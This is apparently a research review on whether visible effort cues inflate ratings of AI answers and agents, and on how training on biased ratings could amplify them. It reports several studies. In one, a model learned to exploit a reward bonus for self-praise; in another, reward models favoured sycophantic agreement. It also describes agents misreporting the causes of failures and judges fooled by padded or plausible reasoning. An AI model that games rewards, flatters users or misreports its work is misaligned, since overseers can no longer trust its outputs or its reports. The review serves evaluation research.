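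Hou and colleagues' analysis of SciArena provides the best evidence that people are voting for content. Length had a positive coefficient in Zhao and colleagues' simpler analysis, but no reliable effect once Hou and colleagues adjusted for unique content and citations. Researchers may therefore prefer longer answers mainly because those answers contain more content. But the two analyses used somewhat different sets of votes, so the adjustment may not explain all of the change.

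The ResearchQA votes gave the opposite result. Length still had a large effect after the adjustment, but unique content had no reliable effect. This result is much less certain because it comes from only 169 votes on answers from a single pair of models. The measure of unique content is also crude. Software estimates how much of one answer's meaning appears in the other, but doesn't assess whether the extra material is correct or useful.

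Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes involving OpenAI's o3, then the leading model on SciArena. They found that o3's answers had more content, covering more points and giving more detail about the papers they cited. The answers also used more technical vocabulary and had a clearer structure, which can improve an answer but can also make it look more expert than it is.

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving accuracy. This suggests that people respond to more than content, but it doesn't show whether longer explanations seem more thorough or seem to have taken more effort.

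Scale AI comes closest to making a claim about effort. It found that slower answers did better even after it adjusted for length and formatting, and it guesses that people may subconsciously associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer. Scale AI did not test this idea, and slower answers could win more votes even if nobody noticed the delay. Some models spend more time reasoning about hard questions, and Scale AI found that this extra reasoning helped mainly on those questions. These models would then be slowest when their answers had the greatest advantage.

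After adjusting for the model and answer length, the compar:IA study found no detectable benefit from a longer total time. So far, the vote data provide little evidence that people reward long answers for the effort behind them.

### Long research reports

Deep research tools are AI agents that search for several minutes and then write a long report with many sources. These reports contain almost every effort cue, and few raters have time to read all the sources.

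Zhao and colleagues asked four researchers to spend an hour with each of several tools, including SciArena and the deep research tools from OpenAI and Google. The participants found that longer reports sometimes contained more useful information when the question was exploratory. But one said the reports could be too long for simple questions, and another said they sometimes explained too much when two or three key papers would do. This suggests that people don't always reward a longer report, though the evidence is weak because there were only four participants and they knew which tool they were using.

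Even on SciArena, where the answers are much shorter, faulty citations can look convincing. In one example, Llama 4 Scout was asked whether researchers formed new partnerships during the pandemic. It said they tended to expand existing ones instead, and cited a paper that was about emergency managers and found that they worked with both existing and new partners. The citation looked relevant, and a reader would have had to open the paper to find the problem.

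A small calculation shows how easily a rater could miss such errors in a long report. Suppose a report has 60 citations, six of which don't support the claims beside them, and the rater opens five at random. The chance that all five are sound is

(54/60) × (53/59) × (52/58) × (51/57) × (50/56) = 0.58

The rater would therefore find no faulty citations more than half the time. The rater would have to open about 19 sources to have at least a 90% chance of finding one.

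Long reports are hard to check, so we should expect more vote inflation for them than for short answers, unless their length annoys people. We can't test this with the SciArena votes because Zhao and colleagues couldn't include deep research tools, which had daily usage limits and no suitable API.

### Effort, authority or checkability?

People may prefer an answer with citations because they think the system worked harder on it. They may also trust it because a citation seems like an endorsement from an outside authority, or because they could check the source. Ding and colleagues favor the last two explanations, and argue that being able to check a source can raise trust even if people never do so.

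Of the possible explanations, effort has the weakest evidence. It would explain why the public favors answers with more citations and seems to accept irrelevant citations. But in Ding and colleagues' experiment, five citations earned no more trust than one, and Hou and colleagues found that answers with repeated citations tended to get fewer votes. An effort explanation would have to assume that people give credit for finding a source but not for citing it again.

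The idea that citations win votes by lending authority fits the finding that one citation can be enough, but it fits less well with the kinds of sources Search Arena voters preferred. After adjusting for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues found small positive coefficients for technology sites (0.073), blogs and community sites (0.061) and social media (0.057), and a negative coefficient for Wikipedia (−0.071). Voters were not simply choosing the most established sources, although they may have rejected Wikipedia because its articles were too broad or out of date for their questions.

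People seem to care about being able to check important claims. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which one should have a citation. People usually chose medical sentences over those from any other category, including 76% of the time over vaguely worded ones. They also chose sentences containing numbers 62% of the time. These are claims where a mistake could matter or a source could settle the question. But Ando and Harada asked directly where citations belonged, and people may not think about this when they vote on a whole answer.

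Votes alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because adding a real citation can make an answer look more laborious, more authoritative and easier to check at once. An experiment could separate these effects by changing only what appears below the answer. A note that the system had read 40 unnamed sources would suggest effort but give people nothing to check. Naming one respected medical journal would add authority with little sign of extra work, and turning that name into a working link would mainly make the claim easier to check.

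## Do many tool calls and large outputs raise ratings of AI agents?

There is little direct evidence on whether seeing dozens of tool calls, or getting a large output such as a code change that touches twenty files, inflates people's ratings of an AI agent. The indirect evidence is mixed. Code reviewers accept large changes from agents less often than small ones. But people who used an agent that showed every step found it more helpful than one that showed less of its work and did about equally well.

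### Do busier agents do better work?

If agents that do more visible work also get better results, raters have good reason to reward it. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) gave agents 24 small coding tasks with differently worded prompts and checked the results with tests hidden from the agents. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran the main experiment 4,644 times, using six open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5.

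One prompt told the agent to develop several approaches, compare them and carry out the best. The open-weight models wrote 2.4 to 7.4 times as much reasoning, but agents succeeded 95.2% of the time with this prompt and 96.5% without it. Another prompt asked for deep thought and roughly doubled the reasoning. An AI judge typically found no more hypotheses, evidence or checks in the longer reasoning traces.

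Prompts that demanded certainty made agents repeat checks that had already passed. Runs with the most redundant checking had a median of 15 tool calls, compared with 6 in runs with none, and succeeded about as often. The comparison between runs shows only an association, and AI judges agreed only moderately about which checks were redundant.

Agents solved nearly all of these tasks, so extra effort could do little to improve the results. Weinberger and Hozez therefore also tested two Claude models on 25 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three settings for how much the models reason.

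| Effort setting | Solved by Claude Sonnet 5 | Solved by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| High | 19 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Extra high | 17 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

At high effort, Sonnet 5 solved every task it had solved at low effort, plus seven more. Opus 5 showed no reliable improvement. Runs at extra-high effort took 23 to 30 more turns per task than runs at low effort, and runs timed out only at the two higher settings.

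*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) reports a larger benefit from effort. In 90 runs, agents built the same web application, a shared board for team discussions, and Mehta scored 14 features of each one. With Claude Opus 4.7, everything worked the first time in 5 of 18 runs at the high effort setting and 16 of 18 at extra high. Giving the agent a browser tool to test its own application raised the median cost by 42% to 68% but did not improve the result. Most faults were in installing and packaging the application, and checking the finished page can't catch those.

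In Mehta's runs without the browser tool or any extra prompt, all six builds at extra-high effort worked the first time, compared with two of six at high effort. Yet both groups typically took about nine minutes, produced about 45,000 tokens and added about 2,200 lines of code, so a rater who went by these cues would have had no reason to prefer the better group. Mehta did not assign the settings at random and studied only one application, so the benefit could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

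Even a full reasoning trace can understate how much work a model did. A 2026 study by Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, cited by Weinberger and Hozez, found that visible traces leave out some of a model's computation.

Some of the large applications in Mehta's runs looked good but didn't work the first time. Some agents got an extra prompt asking for a polished, modern design. At extra-high effort, they wrote about 3,600 to 3,900 lines of code, and the average score for looks rose from 3.0 to about 4.9 out of 5. But only five of these 12 applications worked the first time, compared with all six made without the extra prompt. A common fault was that users couldn't drag cards between columns. The higher score for looks was deserved, but someone who saw only a screenshot might also assume that the application worked better.

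Comparisons between different tasks or models can mislead even more, because a struggling agent takes many steps. At low effort, Sonnet 5 made about 34 tool calls per task on the hard tasks and solved 12 of 25. On eight easier tasks, it made about 5 per task and solved them all. Pooling these runs would associate more tool calls with worse results, even if extra calls helped on every task. In Mehta's study, a small model called Qwen used so many tokens that its two runs would have cost 12 to 50 times as much as a typical run by a leading model, and it got the worst score.

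The number of steps also depends on the harness, the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools. With the same model, task and prompt, Weinberger and Hozez found that Claude Code took two to seven times as many turns as another harness, PI.DEV, at similar success rates. A rater comparing two agent products may therefore see more steps from one because of its harness, not because its model worked more carefully.

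Which steps an agent takes matters more than how many it takes. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran the same test eight times within nine steps, filtering the output differently each time, without finding the cause of the fault. By contrast, when Weinberger and Hozez told agents to do no more than necessary on a task with an ambiguous description, three of five runs failed because the agent never opened the file that listed the requirements. One more tool call to open that file might have prevented each failure.

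An agent's trajectory can also look normal when its work contains errors. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, agents that had made an error in one stage failed to notice it in the next 94.9% of the time. They made only 4% to 18% more tool calls after a failed stage than after a successful one. When tests were still failing at the end of a stage, agents usually blamed something unrelated or an older fault. They did this 321 times, but had first checked by running the test on the original code in only 23 of those cases.

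### What predicts users' ratings?

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) studied people who used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own work. Each time the agent stopped, the chat window showed a prompt to rate it from one to five stars. Only about 5% of sessions got a rating, so the researchers trained a model on 1,747 rated sessions to predict the missing ratings. They call this method PULSE.

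None of the 15 session features in the PULSE model measures the number of steps, the time taken or the size of the code change, so the model can't show whether these affected ratings. The most useful features were the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent pushed code to the project's shared repository, which often means the user was happy with the code. Even the best version's predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the actual ratings. Most of the variation in ratings is therefore unexplained, and effort cues might account for some of it.

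Several features record complaints in users' messages, some about too little work, such as too little testing, and one about additions nobody asked for. The researchers could add the number of tool calls from their session logs, but its correlation with ratings would be as hard to interpret as the one for citation counts.

One PULSE experiment did change what users saw. For complex tasks, some agents began by writing a task list, and users could watch them tick off items as they worked. Satisfaction was 3.1% higher than with agents that made no list. This looks a little like the labor illusion, but the list may also have improved the agent's work. Without it, agents were 12.8% more likely to misunderstand the user, and users complained more often of insufficient analysis. An experiment could isolate the effect of seeing the list by having every agent write one but showing it to only half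 of the users.

Higher reasoning effort also did not clearly raise ratings. Users rated OpenAI's GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, 7.8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 had scored higher on six of seven related benchmarks. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about effort, but it does show that users can prefer a model that does worse on tests.

### Do developers want long explanations?

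In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) conclude that people prefer shorter explanations of code, while AI judges prefer longer ones. The human preference is the opposite of what we would expect if people rewarded AI systems for writing more. The study compared people's votes on 500 pairs of coding answers from Chatbot Arena with the choices of 13 AI judges. It used a method called TRACE, in which an AI model lists ways the answers differ, such as how well they explain the code, and scores each pair on every item. The researchers then estimated how much weight people and the AI judges gave to each item.

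This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the simple prediction that more text raises ratings, because the detailed results are differences between judges and people. For code explanation, GPT-5's coefficient was 0.355 higher than people's, but that could happen if people slightly preferred detailed explanations and GPT-5 strongly preferred them. The item also covers how clear an explanation is, so it doesn't measure length alone.

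Mittal and colleagues also left out prompts that mainly asked for an explanation. The remaining voters wanted working code and may have had little use for a long explanation. When people chose between edits to their own code, they gave more weight to clear code and documentation than AI judges typically did. Developers seem to want text they can use, not necessarily less of it. The votes covered only single answers and edits, so they don't show how developers react to a long log of an agent's steps.

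### How do reviewers treat large changes?

Coding agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can discuss and then merge into their code or reject. Merging is a judgment of the work, though not a rating, and it has consequences for the maintainers because they become responsible for the code.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares 31,268 closed pull requests by agents with 6,135 by people. Maintainers merged 76.8% of the agents' requests and 82.8% of the people's. Each extra commit (a saved set of edits) was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging. A request with a 76.8% chance of merging would have about a 76% chance with one more commit and about 66% with ten more, if the pattern holds that far. The number of files had no reliable association with merging.

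*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two studies of the overall size of agents' changes. Ehsani and colleagues found that maintainers merged larger changes less often, and Destefanis and colleagues found the same pattern for every agent they studied.

Reviewers clearly don't favor volume in general. But they could still give each large change too much credit for effort and merge fewer of them, if large changes are bad enough on average. Large changes may be worse because they can break more things and often attempt something harder. Extra commits can also be repairs that a reviewer asked for.

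Reviewers also vary in how closely they check AI-generated code. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review, while Zhong and colleagues found that people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), four of the five agents received more comments per pull request than people did. Maintainers still tended to merge agents' requests sooner, perhaps because the agents attempted less in them.

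*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests touch fewer files and involve fewer commits than people's. The data on merging may therefore be of little use for understanding large changes across many files, which would look most laborious.

A pull request's description can matter as well as its size. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), reviewers responded faster when an agent's description had more structure. Simpler changes or better code might explain the faster responses. If the structure itself helped, it more likely did so by making the description easier to read than by making the agent seem to have worked harder.

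### What happens when people watch each step?

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent called Pista that pauses after each important step. It explains what it did, shows the formula and lets the user change that step before continuing. Sixteen people did one spreadsheet task with Pista and another with an ordinary version that made all its changes at once and then summarized them.

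People completed 53% of the required parts with Pista and 50% with the ordinary version, but they rated Pista as significantly more helpful. Inflated ratings could produce this pattern, but there are better explanations. Pista let people correct a single step with a short instruction, and afterward they could explain in more detail what the agent had done, which are real benefits even if the spreadsheet is no better. The experiment also had so few people that it could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in completion.

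Some comments suggest that a visible process can make people less careful. One participant trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work. Sabouri and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled users. However, Pista's users found slightly more problems per session on average (2.12) than users of the ordinary version (1.75). Twelve of the 16 participants also felt more ownership of the result with Pista, so the IKEA effect may explain part of its appeal better than the labor illusion does.

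More steps are not always better. Eight people who tried an earlier version of Pista found that very small steps were wordy and interrupted their work, while steps that combined too many operations were hard to check. The researchers therefore made Pista pause only when it changed data or formulas or made a decision that affected later steps.

People who are new to agents disagree about how much of the agent's work they want to see. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people try two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Manus shows a detailed log of its actions beside a live view of its computer, while Operator has a plainer chat window. Some participants wanted progress updates to monitor the agent, but others wanted only the final result. Both groups found the logs hard to follow because dense text obscured the important moments, and one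 participant described "almost an overwhelming amount of information".

Participants also rated how usable each agent was, on a scale that runs to 100.

| Task | Manus (detailed log) | Operator (plainer chat) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| Deciding how to spend $2,000 | 71.2 | 84.2 |
| Making slides | 90.6 | 69.8 |

Manus has the more detailed log but was rated higher only on slides, where it produced richer results and websites often blocked Operator. The ratings therefore seem to have depended more on the results than on the log. But each figure comes from only 9 to 13 people, the difference for the $2,000 task could be chance, and the agents differ in much more than their logs.

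Several participants were impatient because they thought the agents took far longer to use a browser than they themselves would have. One saw the log as a possible cause of the delay rather than a reason to excuse it, and wondered whether hiding the log would make the agent faster.

Other participants praised the agents as thorough, and some judged an agent favorably even after it got stuck. They could have been giving it credit for trying. But none of them had used an agent before, so the novelty may have impressed them, and some blamed themselves for the failure.

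### The same patch with three trajectories

None of these studies varied the number of tool calls displayed while keeping the output fixed, so they can't show whether the calls themselves inflate ratings.

Sites where people vote on agents have the same limitation. The two agents being compared usually produce different work, so voters who prefer the busier agent may be responding to its result. In *CoArena* (2026), users choose blind between two agents' attempts at a task on a computer desktop. *DSArena* (2026) collects blind votes on pairs of data analyses and relates them to features of each agent's run and report.

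*BrowserArena* (2025) has people compare agents that navigate websites, and it counts votes even when both agents fail, in order to measure partial progress. However, voters may think an agent that clicked through thirty pages got further than one that stopped after three, even if both were equally far from finishing.

A direct test would show raters the same final patch, meaning the same edit to the code, with one of three trajectories.

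| Trajectory | Tool calls | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | Opens the right file, makes the edit and runs the tests |
| Long and useful | 40 | Also reads the requirements, reproduces the fault and tries unusual inputs |
| Long and redundant | 40 | Also opens unrelated files and repeats tests that have already passed |

The experimenters could get these trajectories by running an agent many times on a small fault, using prompts like the ones that Weinberger and Hozez found to cause redundant checking, and picking runs that ended in the same edit. Every rater would see the same closing message, stated running time and replay length, so that only the steps differed.

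Half of the raters would be experienced programmers and half novices. Within each group, some would have one minute to inspect the patch, and others would have fifteen minutes and could run the code. Some patches would contain a fault that none of the displayed tests catch, so the experimenters could see whether a long trajectory makes people accept bad code.

The comparison between the short and redundant trajectories matters most, because the redundant steps add no evidence that the patch works. If raters score the redundant version higher, the extra steps have clearly inflated its rating. A lower score would suggest that raters think the agent was struggling, or that the log annoys them. The useful trajectory could fairly earn a higher score from a rater with only a minute to check, since it shows that the patch passed more tests.

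Novices may be unable to tell the two long trajectories apart, in which case they should reward both or neither. Experts should be able to tell them apart if they read closely. If raters treat effort as evidence of quality, giving them more time to check should also shrink the differences, just as a careful check reduced the influence of an empty cue in the earlier calculation. If the differences stayed the same after fifteen minutes of testing, gratitude or habit would be a better explanation.

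Raters should score the patch and the agent separately. An expert might think the patch is equally good in all three cases and still prefer the agent that found it in five steps, which would be sensible if tool calls take time and cost money. A form with a single score would mix the two judgments. Raters should also say how hard they think the agent worked, because they may not see forty quick calls as more effort than five.

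If the true difference between the short and redundant versions is 0.2 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 390 ratings of each version, each from a different person, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To show that a difference of 0.4 after one minute of checking falls to 0.2 after fifteen, it would need about 780 ratings in each of four groups. For expert raters, the fifteen-minute checks alone would take about 390 hours, or roughly ten working weeks for one person. That is a modest cost for a company that already pays people to rate its agents.

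## What would effort-biased ratings do in training, and how can the bias be reduced?

If raters slightly favor work that looks laborious, training a model on their ratings could give it a strong tendency to produce such work. No study seems to have traced the effect of effort cues from human ratings to a trained model's behavior, so the best guides are a calculation and studies of similar biases.

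### From a slight preference to a habit

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for where this kind of training ends up if it works perfectly:

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and the values are scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β limits how far the model can drift from where it started. When β is small, even small differences in reward change the model a lot.

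Suppose a model can fix the login fault equally well with a short run or a long, laborious-looking one, but biased raters choose the long run about 57% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference adds about 0.3 to the long run's reward. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a long run by e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20. A model that started with an even split would then choose the long run about 95% of the time.

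The table shows how the result depends on β and on how often the model chose long runs before training.

| Long runs before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.3 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 73% | 95% |
| 10% | 13% | 23% | 69% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 17% |

When β is 1, a model that starts with an even split reproduces the raters' 57%. Smaller values of β exaggerate the raters' preference. The value 0.1 is only an example, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

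The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the raters' bias exactly, that nothing offsets the bias, and that training reaches its ideal end point. A large enough drop in quality or penalty for length could offset the bias. But if the long run's fix were worse by 0.1 on the reward scale, the model would still choose the long run 88% of the time.

### What studies of other biases show

Reward models can exaggerate raters' preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rewrite answers to increase one feature, such as length or jargon, while changing little else. They compared the preferences of four reward models with those of people. On the jargon pairs, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Yet the raters behind the training data only slightly preferred jargon, choosing the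 answer that contained it 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

A few biased examples may be enough to bias a reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that a reward model preferred answers with lists 51% of the time after ordinary training. When pairs in which the answer with a list won made up 0.7% of the training data, that figure rose to 77.5%.

The closest account of how biased ratings end up changing a model's behavior concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested public reward models on questions in which the user had stated a false belief. For about 30% to 40% of these questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the belief. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question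 and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

Researchers could run a similar test for effort bias with few resources. They would give reward models the same fix, once with a short log and once with a log full of redundant steps, and compare the scores. If the version with the redundant log scored higher, they could then check whether selecting outputs by reward led to longer logs.

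In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied the last step, in which a biased reward affects a model's behavior. They trained a small model on scores from an AI judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the feature was too rare for the model to discover during training.

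Biased ratings could do substantial harm. On a set of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without an added bias. When the judge rewarded self-praise, the model scored 36.1 after training, lower than where it started.

Wang and colleagues also found that the model exploited a feature sooner when it tended to accompany good answers early in training. This result comes from only six runs, but it is worrying because effort cues often do accompany good work.

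A trained agent may make many tool calls for reasons other than rater bias. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a training method for research agents that includes a direct reward for using search tools enough. An agent trained this way could search more than it needs to even if no rater had seen its log.

### Equal displays and statistical adjustment

Chen and colleagues propose that voting sites either show every answer in the same way, so that no answer gains from its display, or record how each answer appeared and adjust the votes for it. The replay lottery suggests that a uniform display would help, but a site can't give two answers the same length or number of sources without changing the answers.

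Displaying all responses the same way also makes less sense if a leaderboard is meant to measure the whole service. Chen and colleagues note that delivery then belongs in the score. They also recommend reporting how often people ask follow-up questions, because votes may not reflect the downside of waiting.

Statistical adjustment can correct for cues inside the answer, as Arena's does for length. Developers can also adjust the reward model before they train with it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that such an adjustment reduced the advantage of long answers and improved results on other benchmarks.

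Lamparth and colleagues had a less encouraging result when they trained a small Llama model with a length penalty. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither problem appeared when they trained without the penalty. They argue that a reward model can favor several related features at once, so penalizing one can push the trained model towards another.

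Something similar could happen with effort cues. A model that loses reward for long answers might add more citations or describe its checks more confidently. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the newly trained model's outputs for several biases, because an adjustment can look successful on older outputs. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved elsewhere.

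Bharadwaj and colleagues tried changing the training data instead. They added pairs in which a good answer ranked above a worse one that they had rewritten to be longer, use more jargon or have another unwanted feature. This reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 17 points for jargon but only 3 for length, and rose slightly for list formatting and sycophancy. Developers could try the same method with agents by adding redundant test runs to the logs of bad fixes.

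### Changing how people rate

A rating form could ask about specific claims before asking for an overall impression. Chen and colleagues propose asking readers how likely a checkable claim is to be correct, mainly to find out whether the display changes readers' beliefs about accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested whether asking about claims first reduces effort bias. It might help, since the order of questions mattered in Cho and Schwarz's experiments. But a rater who can't check a claim may judge its accuracy by effort too.

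Giving raters more time is promising in theory. Suppose a careful check reduced the login raters' bias from 0.3 to 0.11, the same proportional reduction as in the earlier calculation about a research report. The model would then choose the long run 75% of the time instead of 95%. That is much better, but training can still amplify even a small remaining bias. No experiment on ratings of AI systems seems to have varied both the checking time and an effort cue.

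A third option is to tell raters that the cue means nothing. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would test this and also help explain why people prefer text that appears gradually. Everyone would see the same answer start and finish at the same times, but some would see it appear at a readable pace and others would see most of it arrive in a burst at the end. The researchers would tell half of each group that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did.

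This information should weaken people's preference for the unfolding text if they were inferring effort from it, but should make little difference if they preferred it because it was easier to read, since the text would be just as easy to read as before.

The second result would be harder to interpret than the first, because people may reward effort out of habit even after they are told how the software works. The researchers should also ask people how hard they think the model worked. If the information lowered these estimates but didn't change the ratings, perceived effort would be an unlikely explanation.

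If unfolding text normally raises ratings by 0.3 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 350 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that the information removes this effect completely. It would need about 1,400 in each group to have the same chance of detecting that the information halves the effect.

A warning might work, since one did with Labroo and Kim's blurry advert. It is also easy to add and, unlike hiding an agent's log, doesn't take any information away from the rater.

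### The cost of hiding the process

Hiding an agent's steps from raters keeps them from being impressed by the number of steps, but it also hides shortcuts and unauthorized actions. For example, an agent might refund a customer without checking whether the customer is entitled to the money, then send the same reply as an agent that did check.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured this problem with AI judges. He simulated a customer-support desk, with 100 correct runs and 300 runs that each had one planted fault. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the reply in a correct run. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply couldn't distinguish these runs from correct ones. It flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

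When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. Both the full log and the instruction mattered. When the model saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, the gap between how often it flagged these faults and how often it flagged the matching correct runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69.

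Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply in 50 runs, and the judge still caught only 9, although it checked each step. A smaller model flagged nearly every run, including all 100 correct ones. These results come from simple, artificial faults, and human raters might do better or worse. But no rater can detect a skipped check from a reply that would look the same if the check had been done.

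Developers could reduce this trade-off by splitting the job between two groups of raters. One group would score the finished work without seeing the log. The other would read the log and answer specific questions, such as whether the agent checked eligibility before it moved money. The second group would not give an overall score, so they would have less opportunity to reward a long log. Simple programs could answer some of the questions. In Mohammadi's simulation, a program with eight fixed rules caught 200 of the 300 faults and raised no false alarms.

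No study seems to have tested this split with human raters. The split would also cost more than asking one person for one score, and the people who read the log would still need to know what to look for.

### Do AI judges escape the bias?

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters. These models may also have learned to associate signs of effort with quality, even though they have no reason to feel grateful for the effort.

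In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested whether seeing the reasoning behind an answer changes an AI judge's verdict. The table covers 500 factual questions answered by the small model Qwen3-8B, which got only 23.2% right. The researchers class the first two judges as weak and the other three as strong.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed, no reasoning shown | Wrong answers passed, reasoning shown | Right answers passed, no reasoning shown | Right answers passed, reasoning shown |
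|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

Seeing the reasoning made the weak judges accept many more wrong answers. DeepSeek and Claude became better at rejecting wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, mainly because most of the answers were wrong. If half had been right and Claude had accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as it did here, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%.

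The strong judges did worse when the reasoning came from a stronger model. Tu and colleagues report that every judge became more likely to pass wrong answers after seeing reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge may therefore need to be more capable than the model it is judging, which is difficult when that model is among the best available. The judges were also not allowed to reason before answering, and newer judges that do so may do better.

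The weak judges seem to respond more to fluent, plausible arguments than to the amount of work on display. When Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant statements to the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 91% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 49% to 18%. The additions made the reasoning longer but broke its flow, so the judges were not simply rewarding length.

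Length can still sway AI judges in other settings. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a finding by Saito and colleagues that AI judges favor longer answers more than people do. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes a related bias toward answers that look informative among AI judges of answers about images. These judges were more than 65% accurate when the worse answer looked more informative in 32% of cases, but only slightly better than guessing when it did in half. Training a model on such a judge's ratings could make the problem worse over time, because the model would learn to make even its bad answers look informative.

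*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon et al., 2025) showed that AI judges respond to surface features that should not affect whether they call code correct. Faros AI, which sells software for evaluating engineering work, reported in *The effort halo* that its AI judge gave high scores to some code that failed every test. The company thinks this happened because the code looked like the work of a thorough engineer.

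Faros AI's own experiments give little support to the name "effort halo". Adding comments to failed code barely changed its score, and adding logging and error handling lowered the score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company attributed the effect to overall coding style after ruling out other explanations. No research paper seems to have reported the same finding, so it is best treated as a lead to follow up.

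Letting AI judges run checks should make them rely less on appearances. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that gather evidence before giving a verdict, and *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites evidence that combining judges that run code with judges that only read it works best. But in an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 rows of a database, then failed the agent anyway because of a false note from a supposed expert.

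*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes the most relevant test for AI agents, which is to add redundant steps to a good trajectory and measure how often an AI judge prefers the longer version. That test has no results yet. KC ran a similar test only on ordinary text, where a small model preferred answers padded with repeated sentences 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi. Each figure comes from about 40 judgments, and neither shows how a judge would react to an agent that made forty tool calls when five were enough.
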